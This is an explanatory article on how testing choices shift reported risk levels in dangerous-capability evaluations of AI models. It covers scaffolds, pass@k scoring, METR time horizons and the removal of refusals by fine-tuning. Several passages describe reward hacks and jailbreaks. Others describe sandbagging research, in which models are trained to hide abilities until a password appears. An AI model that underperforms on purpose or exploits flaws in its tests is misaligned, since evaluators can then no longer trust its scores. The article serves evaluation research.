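# Researcher Degrees of Freedom in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: How Testing Choices Shift Reported Risk Levels

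## How a capability test becomes a risk level

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into protected computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests while they build a model and before they release it. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards, and then assign the model to a category, called its risk level. Testers have to make many decisions, such as which version of the model to test, how long to let it work, and what counts as success. Most of these decisions have several reasonable options, and the choice among them can change the score.

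A good deal can hang on the outcome. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, the higher of two thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Two weeks and some further evaluations later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did. That means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level, and the designation brought a requirement for stronger safeguards. (The framework's second version dates from April 2025 and may not be the last word: OpenAI was already rewriting it that August, according to Constantin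 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

An imaginary developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. All the numbers in this example are invented. The team has to make a choice at each numbered step.

1. The team writes a threat scenario: who the attacker is, what they want and what they can spend. A lone criminal with a subscription will get less out of a model than a government agency with its own engineers, so this choice affects nearly all the later ones.
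2. It picks tasks to stand in for the scenario. Attacking a real power company is out of the question, so the team builds 40 practice networks and hides a secret string of text behind the defences of each.
3. It picks a version of the model. This could be a copy saved partway through training, the version meant for release, or a variant with its safety refusals trained away. A model that declines to attack reveals little about whether it could.
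4. It writes the prompt, the instructions the model receives. One sentence would do. So would a page of advice on tools and tactics.
5. It picks a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model alone only produces text. With a scaffold it can run a command, read the output and try something else.
6. It sets a token budget. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and the budget is the maximum number that a model may process and produce in one attempt. The team allows two million.
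7. It decides how many attempts to make at each task. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model can fail a task and then solve it on the next try. The team settles on ten.
8. It decides on grading, meaning how to tell whether, or how far, an attempt succeeded. Here a program can check for the secret string. A written attack plan has no string to check, and for that a team might use human experts or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Even the string leaves room for argument. Suppose the model found it in a log file that the task's builders had left readable by mistake. Evaluators call this kind of thing a reward hack, a pass that exploits a flaw in the test.
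9. It reduces 400 attempts to a summary score. Say the model broke into 10 networks every time, into another 10 on two tries out of ten, and never into the remaining 20. Its average success rate is then 30%, but it got into 50% of the networks at least once. The usual notation is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. So pass@1 is 30% and pass@10 is 50%.
10. It compares the score with the threshold. The policy describes an ability in words, so the team needs a number to represent it. OpenAI fixes such numbers in advance and calls them indicative thresholds. Our team has chosen 40%.
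11. It assigns a risk level, weighing the score together with whatever other evidence it has.
12. It selects the safeguards that the level calls for, such as closer monitoring of users or tighter security around the model itself.

The model in this example is below the threshold on pass@1 and above it on pass@10. Either score is defensible, and which one fits better depends on the threat scenario in step 1. Pass@1 suits an attacker who gets caught after one failed break-in, while pass@10 suits one who can keep trying.

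A specification is one complete combination of testing and analysis choices. If each of the first ten steps had only two defensible options, this evaluation would have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, specifications, and a developer would normally report a handful. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run or re-analyse a study under every reasonable specification and report all the results. They often use a specification curve, which plots the results in order of size and shows the choices behind each one below the plot.

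Real evaluations follow similar steps, but more goes wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then launch six runs per task on a separate, larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, each with a token limit and a time limit. Some runs have to be restarted because infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair. Afterwards the staff look for reward hacks, check whether the token budget was large enough, and re-score runs where several human reviewers agree that they should. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff make quite a few of these decisions after seeing how the model is doing.

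### Time horizons

METR's best-known summary score is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it because a percentage on a benchmark has no obvious meaning outside that benchmark, while "tasks that take a professional two hours" has one.

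METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. Tasks in the original set ranged from picking out a shell script from four file names (three seconds) to writing a script to convert a data file (56 minutes) to speeding up financial software (eight hours). Next, the AI attempts every task several times (eight in the original study), and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark is a level chosen to represent human performance.

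The last step is to fit a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of human time. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The fitting procedure picks *h* and β for each AI so that the curve matches its passes and fails as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a one-half chance of success, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts for as much as going from four hours to eight.

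If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon. A shallower slope would widen that gap, and in the original data the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in that first study. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

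A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person; the AI usually finishes several times faster. The result doesn't extend to all two-hour work, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and are tidier than most jobs. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be much quicker.

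The formula also depends on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. On their account, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes it awkward to set a threshold in hours, because steps that look equal on the scale may be very unequal gains in ability.

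### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered the general problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. In capability testing, the phrase can have a similar meaning, namely the defensible choices in running and analysing a study that can change its result.

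Psychologists conventionally accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments on pure noise and allowed the researcher four ordinary choices. The researcher could use either of two outcome measures or their average, add ten participants per group if the first result wasn't significant, control for gender or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions or keep them all. With all four choices available, at least one analysis was statistically significant in 60.7% of the simulations. Simmons and colleagues also used this kind of flexibility in a real experiment, and truthfully reported that students were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four".

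*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that researcher degrees of freedom can distort a result even when nobody cheats or tries many analyses and keeps what works. Write *y* for the data, φ for the details of the analysis, and T for the test result. An honest researcher who fixes φ beforehand computes T(*y*; φ). Someone fishing for a result computes T for many versions of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually compute T(*y*; φ(*y*)). They run a single analysis, and can truthfully say so, but its details depend on the data, and different data would have led them to a different and equally sensible analysis.

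The same thing could happen in a capability evaluation. A team might expect a score of around 30% and get 12%. Because that looks wrong, someone reads the transcripts, finds that the scaffold was cutting off long outputs, and fixes it. The new score is 31%, so the team stops looking and misses a second bug that lowers the score by another 15 points. Had the first score been 31%, nobody would have read the transcripts at all. Each decision was correct, but the final score still depends partly on what the team expected.

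The analogy with psychology is limited, though, because an evaluator's job may require trying twenty scaffolds and reporting the strongest result, which would be wrong for a psychologist to do with twenty analyses.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Under-elicitation is testing that gets less from a model than a relevant user could. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure might mean either that it lacks the ability or that the prompt was poor, the scaffold clumsy or the budget too small.

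Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from an older model. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw) in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Another team then built a new scaffold, Project Naptime, and with it the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The model's weights had not changed, so treating the 5% as a ceiling would have badly underestimated what it could do.

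Under its policy, OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available, at the highest-capability settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because people who later use or misuse the model may elicit more capability from it than the testers did.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, since there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its best. Taken strictly, that would make every reassuring result worthless, which seems too strong. They concede that where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators only need to find more of the model's abilities than attackers will. If specialists work for months on a model without refusals and still fail, that is decent evidence about what an amateur could manage.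 It is much weaker evidence about a well-funded state, and they regard it as weaker still for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

A genuine success excludes reward hacks and answers the model had memorised. Even genuine successes can give an inflated success rate. Suppose a team tests twenty equally good scaffolds on 40 attempts each, and each has a true success rate of 30%. The best of the twenty will typically score above 40% by luck alone. Its successes still show that the model has the ability, but the rate is too high, and in the example above it would have crossed the threshold. METR protects against this by separating the dev set from the test set, so that the runs used to select the scaffold are not the runs used to calculate the score.

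### Chance, choice and faulty tasks

When two evaluations of the same model disagree, there are three places to look for the reason.

A model's test results vary partly by chance from run to run. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, six runs will give an extreme result (at most one success, or at least five) about 22% of the time. Much of this variation averages out over many tasks, and it doesn't affect all tasks equally. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed another third. Its results varied between runs only on the rest. Evaluators can reduce this kind of variation by doing as many runs as their budget allows.

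More runs do not remove the variation that comes from choosing between statistical specifications. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) fitted a range of reasonable alternative curves to the existing results for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which METR also considers reasonable, cut the 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR edited the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was strictly better performance. Occasional failures on easy tasks had given the logistic curve a shallow slope that extended to much longer tasks, and without them the curve could drop more steeply. These shifts all come from choices in the analysis, and choices about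 prompts, scaffolds and budgets are a further source of variation.

The tasks themselves can also be broken, mislabelled or unrepresentative, which makes a result wrong even if it is repeatable. In January 2026, METR revised its original set of 170 tasks, removing 15 and changing the definition, the human time estimate or both for another 53 (METR, 2026). According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in the revised set have no usable human timing, so an expert's estimate is used instead. These estimates are rough, and METR estimates that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true value.

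It is unclear whether errors in the human times raise or lower the horizons. METR estimates that correcting for random noise in these times might lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts, which METR omitted, raises horizons by 28–47%. The same analysis found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

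METR's published confidence intervals cover only part of this uncertainty. To compute them, its analysts repeatedly resample task families, tasks and runs at random and refit the curve each time. The intervals therefore reflect chance differences between runs and the chance selection of tasks. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The intervals leave out the choice of curve and errors in the human times.

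The trend is much steadier than the individual estimates. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues explain that this is expected because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models together. But a capability threshold applies to one model's level on one date, so the shared error doesn't cancel.

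## Which version of the model is tested, and how it is asked

Besides the version of a model it plans to release, a developer usually has copies saved during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. It may also have a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. A few developers also fine-tune the model, training it further on material about the dangerous subject.

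Most of these versions represent different kinds of users. The release version shows what someone can get by asking and accepting any refusals. A helpful-only version is closer to what an attacker gets after finding a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model drop its refusals) or splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. A version fine-tuned on the dangerous subject represents an attacker who has the model's weights and the data, money and skill to keep training it. Checkpoints don't correspond to any outside user, and developers test them mainly for early warning, since waiting for the final version would leave little time to react. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, some with safety training and some helpful-only, and then the release candidate.

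Commercial models also come with filters outside the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has these filters and Mythos 5 doesn't. When Fable 5's filters detect hacking work, they send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its system card for the pair (the technical report published with a release), Anthropic therefore found Fable 5 about level with Opus 4.8 on cyber tests and Mythos 5 far ahead. Scores reported by the news site CyberScoop give a rough idea of the gap. On a test of writing working exploits, Opus 4.8 averaged 5 out of 16, while Mythos Preview, which is modestly weaker than Mythos 5, scored closer to 10.

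Whether a new model appears better at hacking than the last one can depend on whether it is tested with safeguards. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the cyber evaluations without safeguards, but the two were comparable with them. Safeguards also change between releases. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic presents as a difference from Fable 5. A score on that kind of task could therefore rise from one release to the next even if the underlying model had stayed the same.

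### When a refusal counts as a failure

If the grader counts refusals as wrong answers, the score reflects both what a model can do and what it is willing to do. A model that could solve a fraction *c* of the tasks but refuses a fraction *r* of them at random will score *c*(1 − *r*). If *c* is 60% and *r* is 50%, the model scores 30%, and the imaginary team with a 40% threshold would wrongly place it below the threshold. Dividing the score by 1 − *r* recovers the 60% only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks at the same rate. There is little reason to expect that, so it is safer to test a version that doesn't refuse.

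In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The release version scored 0% because it refused to answer. After further training, part of which removed the refusals, the model scored above the experts.

Refusals are a bigger problem in some subjects than in others. gpt-oss refused a substantial share of questions on only one of the four internal biology tests, and it refused none on the cyber tests. OpenAI's o3 refused 0.7% of the time on cyber tasks, so Wallace and colleagues used its commercial version for those.

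Refusals can also hide a lack of ability. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the fully trained version of Claude Opus 5 refused, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether it could have run a campaign. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to do so on its own, which is reassuring evidence about capability.

### Training a model to do its worst

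The weights of gpt-oss-120b are open, so anyone can download the model and alter it. OpenAI could not recall the model or filter what people did with it after releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried, before the release, to build the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

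The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving performance on general benchmarks. For biology, they also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that o3 had inserted. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to exploit a security weakness to reach a hidden string.

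Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and had a browser. The training helped very little in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Removing refusals couldn't help, since gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser didn't help either, because 74% of the time the model didn't try to use it. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

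These results helped OpenAI decide whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss reached the company's "High" threshold, the one below Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other internal biology tests, which suggested that it was below High too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the model was below High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

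The biology case depended heavily on one test. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement, pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR asked OpenAI to check that test again and to train gpt-oss on more material like it. OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and added protocols with planted errors to the training. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts. METR also asked which results would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them.

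The gap was smaller on other tests. On four external biology evaluations run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, though SecureBio's wider assessment placed it below o3 in reliability and depth. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Still, this was a far more serious attempt to find that maximum than testing the release version, and it is fairly strong evidence of what an amateur attacker could achieve.

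Two teams fine-tuning the same model could choose different data, budgets and stopping points, and end up with quite different models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on how fine-tuning affects safety for using "limited and seemingly random experimental settings". They want researchers to choose a specific ability that the fine-tuning should produce, and to base the set-up on that goal. Fine-tuning can also remove safety training even when the data is harmless, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns, so some users will end up with a less guarded model without meaning to.

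Developers have published less of this kind of testing for models whose weights stay private. A former OpenAI employee argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their risks by not testing versions trained on a dangerous task. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited public evidence that it was doing so. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI did test such versions, but of an open-weight model.

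### Tests with a known answer

A low score from a real model is ambiguous, so researchers have also deliberately hidden abilities in models to see which methods recover them. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) uses two kinds of model. The first, called password-locked, is trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it doesn't. The second gets a further round of training, called circuit breaking, that makes its internal states differ too when the password is missing. This is meant to make the ability harder to recover, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which reuses both designs.

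Fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities. Prompting could help but was less dependable. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offer an explanation for this failure. In the password-locked models they studied, accuracy stays at the locked level until one internal quantity comes close to its normal value. Setting that quantity directly recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance in eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning did.

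If ordinary under-elicitation ever works this way, it could badly mislead an evaluator, because a score that stops rising would be weaker evidence of the model's limit than it looks. A team might try harder and harder, see no improvement, and conclude that it had reached that limit when a little more effort would have revealed the capability.

Fine-tuning can teach a model an ability as well as reveal one it already had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), a few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock an ability, even when they came from only part of the subject. That looks much more like revealing than teaching. The gpt-oss biology training probably did some of both. An attacker who can fine-tune gets an equally useful model either way, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model was holding back.

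Sandbagging that researchers train into a model may also be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises on its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives this warning about its own positive results with training, since a model that underperforms because of its goals or its own reasoning might resist training more. Tests on password-locked models can therefore show that a method is inadequate, but not that it will work on a model that nobody locked on purpose.

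### Prompts and worked examples

Outside testers often can't fine-tune a model, so they have to rely on the prompt. The prompt can affect the score by specifying what counts as success, or by making the same request look routine or malicious, which can avoid or trigger a refusal. Worked examples show the model what form an answer should take, and sometimes how to reach it. Brown and colleagues studied the effect of examples in 2020, and Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that models responded to formatting changes that didn't alter a prompt's meaning.

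More recent models still need careful handling. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own chat format, and in the model card OpenAI calls correct use of that format critical for getting the best performance. In a long conversation, for instance, the software should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. An outside tester who doesn't know this could get a lower score and have no obvious sign of the mistake. (A keyword in the prompt also sets how much gpt-oss reasons before answering.)

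Evaluators can also give the model part of the solution. OpenAI tested its simulated network attacks with the goal alone, with a rough plan, and with some of the solution code. Wallace and colleagues report that every model scored zero unless it had hints. The model card, published the same month, reports that no model solved any scenario, even with hints. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, a near-final checkpoint and the release version, so Wallace and colleagues caution that their numbers are not exactly comparable. It is unclear whether this difference explains the disagreement.

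The largest recent experiment on instructions concerns red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a model to find its faults. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five real sets of instructions from organisations such as Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model adapt each set to three types of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 resulting versions to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models.

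Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Success was more common when instructions included examples and less common when they explicitly defined harm. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model served as both attacker and target.

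The findings about detail are more reliable than the others because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the level of detail. Length, examples and definitions came with the five original templates, so some other difference between the templates could explain those findings. The experiment also measured how often the attacks produced harmful content, which depends on a model's willingness as much as its ability. It therefore gives good reason to publish the instructions along with the results, but it doesn't show how many points a better prompt would add to a capability score.

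### Multiple choice or open-ended answers

A model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Guessing therefore shrinks the differences between models' scores. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve commercial models a large set of chemistry questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 44.0% right and GPT-5.5 got 79.5%, less than twice as many. Under the guessing formula, those scores correspond to knowing about 25% and 73% of the answers, nearly three times as many.

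Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model can recognise an answer, but someone planning an attack has no list of options to show it. Jin and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model could recall without help. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a multiverse analysis discussed later, examines how much changing the format shifts safety scores.

The format of ProtocolQA may have mattered for gpt-oss. OpenAI rewrote 108 of its multiple-choice questions to require short written answers, which it describes as harder and more realistic. This was the only biology test on which o3 had fallen short of the experts, so it contributed most to keeping o3 below High. But o3 might not have passed the multiple-choice version either, because the 19 scientists who set the baseline also answered the open-ended questions and would presumably have done better with a list of options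 too. A model's score and the human baseline need to come from the same format.

### Knowledge, refusal and harm

Jin and colleagues built FUSE to measure knowledge, defence and harm in the same models. They tested knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. To measure defence, an automated attacker pressed each model for harmful help over five rounds in 298 scenarios, and an LLM judge scored how well the model resisted. To measure harm, the judge rated how usable each model's answers to 200 open-ended technical questions would be for causing harm, counting only the questions the model answered.

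Models that score alike on one of the three measures can differ on another. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge, but scored 89.9 and 60.2 out of 100 on defence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.6 on defence, level with the best, yet its answers to the harm questions it did answer were rated the most usable of any model's. Across the twelve models, the correlations between the three measures were weak to moderate. Twelve models are too few to establish how closely the measures are related, but a refusal rate clearly cannot replace a test of knowledge.

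A single reported score also depends on how empty replies are counted. Three Claude Opus models returned empty replies in 68% to 79% of the turns in the defence test, probably because a filter outside the model had intercepted them. FUSE counts an empty reply as a successful refusal when it measures defence and as a wrong answer when it measures knowledge. Each rule is defensible, but both make a heavily filtered model look safer.

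The effect on rankings can be dramatic. Jin and colleagues multiply the share of harm questions that a model answers by the average severity of its answers, to get its expected harm per question. If empty replies count as harmless, Opus 4.8 scores 63.9, the third lowest of the twelve. If they count as though the model had answered with its usual severity, it scores 77.2, the highest of all. The first figure describes what a customer receives through the filtered service. The second is a rough estimate for someone who has got around the filter. (The judge rated harm about 18 points higher than human experts did, so the order of the models means more than the scores themselves.)

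The choice of questions also affected the knowledge ranking, but less. Only 304 of the 3,773 questions concerned specific hazards, and most of the rest tested the science that someone would need to learn first. GPT-5.5 led on the full set and DeepSeek-V4-Pro led on the 304 hazard questions, by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

A developer could truthfully publish whichever of these quantities looked best. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts, although anyone who downloads such a model can train it to stop refusing.

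## Scaffolds and tools

Two teams can test the same version of a model on the same tasks and get very different scores because they use different scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around the model. It reads the model's output, carries out any action the output specifies, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

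### What a scaffold does during an attempt

An attempt starts with the system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the task, the tools and how to submit an answer. A prompt written for one setting can mislead a model in another. People mostly use Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, interactively, checking the work as it proceeds. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex on automated tests, the model often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, even though there was no user. This is harmless at the end of an attempt, but stopping halfway for permission would make the model fail the task.

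The set of tools a model can call may be small. For Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) provides only a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers. The available tools and instructions affect how a model approaches a task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can rerun the code behind a scientific paper. Claude Opus 4.5 read its answer off a picture of a chart in 3% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and in 62% of runs in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark. Reading the chart worked well after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the model used it as a fallback.

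The scaffold runs the tool and returns the result, so a capable model can fail if that result is wrong or incomplete. On one CORE-Bench task, the CORE-Agent scaffold's links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so the input folder looked empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published figure instead and submitted one from a different experiment. It passed the same task in two other scaffolds. Opus 4.6 had a similar problem with the links in CORE-Agent, but it repaired them and passed.

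A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long attempt the scaffold has to drop or summarise older material. If a summary leaves out a password that the model found an hour earlier, the model has to find it again. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), 33 attempts ended in an error because the conversation had outgrown the model's limit, and 27 of these came from one model in one scaffold. Some scaffolds can't support long attempts. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) ran a scaffold called ARTEMIS for 16 hours, but Codex, Claude Code and the other scaffolds in the comparison could not keep going for ten hours.

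When a command fails, the scaffold can return the error message, retry automatically or have a second copy of the model review what went wrong. Nadgir and colleagues found that 95% of attempts succeeded when the agent fixed the cause of an error, compared with 68% when it threw the code away and started again. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Agents fixed the cause 82% of the time in Codex and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent.

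Finally, the answer has to reach the grader in time and in the right form. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code worked out one correct CORE-Bench answer, but the 45-minute limit passed before the scaffold collected it. METR re-scored some correct answers after finding that its scoring code had rejected them because they contained spaces or line breaks. All of these failures look like the model lacks ability unless somebody reads the transcripts.

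### Commercial scaffolds against simpler ones

METR measures most of its time horizons with two general scaffolds, and some readers have doubted the results for that reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into optimising Claude Code and Codex for their own models, so one might expect those scaffolds to do much better. METR tested this in February 2026.

One of METR's two usual scaffolds, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. METR already had time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, keeping each model's token budget the same in both scaffolds (8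 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5).

Neither commercial scaffold was significantly better than the one it was compared with: Claude Code against ReAct, and Codex against Triframe. METR resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons, much as it does for its confidence intervals. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if there was a difference, Triframe was probably better.

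This is good evidence against a large advantage for the commercial scaffolds, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because time horizon estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Some of that uncertainty comes from the selection of tasks, which should affect two scaffolds similarly, but the rest could hide a real difference between them.

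METR also checked whether its tests had put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it approached the token limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. Staff also looked for technical faults in transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the usual scaffold. This check could only favor the commercial scaffolds, because it would have missed any fault that held back ReAct or Triframe, but they still did not outperform those two.

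The choice of baseline scaffold also mattered. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in METR's ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 did better in its Triframe scaffold, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with the one that seemed to suit the model better. If METR had used ReAct for both models, Codex might have looked stronger.

### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace found much larger effects on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The experiment shows how much a scaffold can change a score, but GAIA tests general assistance, so the effect could differ on tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking or biology. Starace pre-registered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data, which limits the researcher's freedom to choose whichever analysis looks best afterwards.

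The experiment compared ReAct with two scaffolds that make the model plan first. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one role writes a plan, another carries it out, and a third reviews the answer and can send it back. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt, with no review. Each of five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in every scaffold. These are the scores on the harder questions:

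| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
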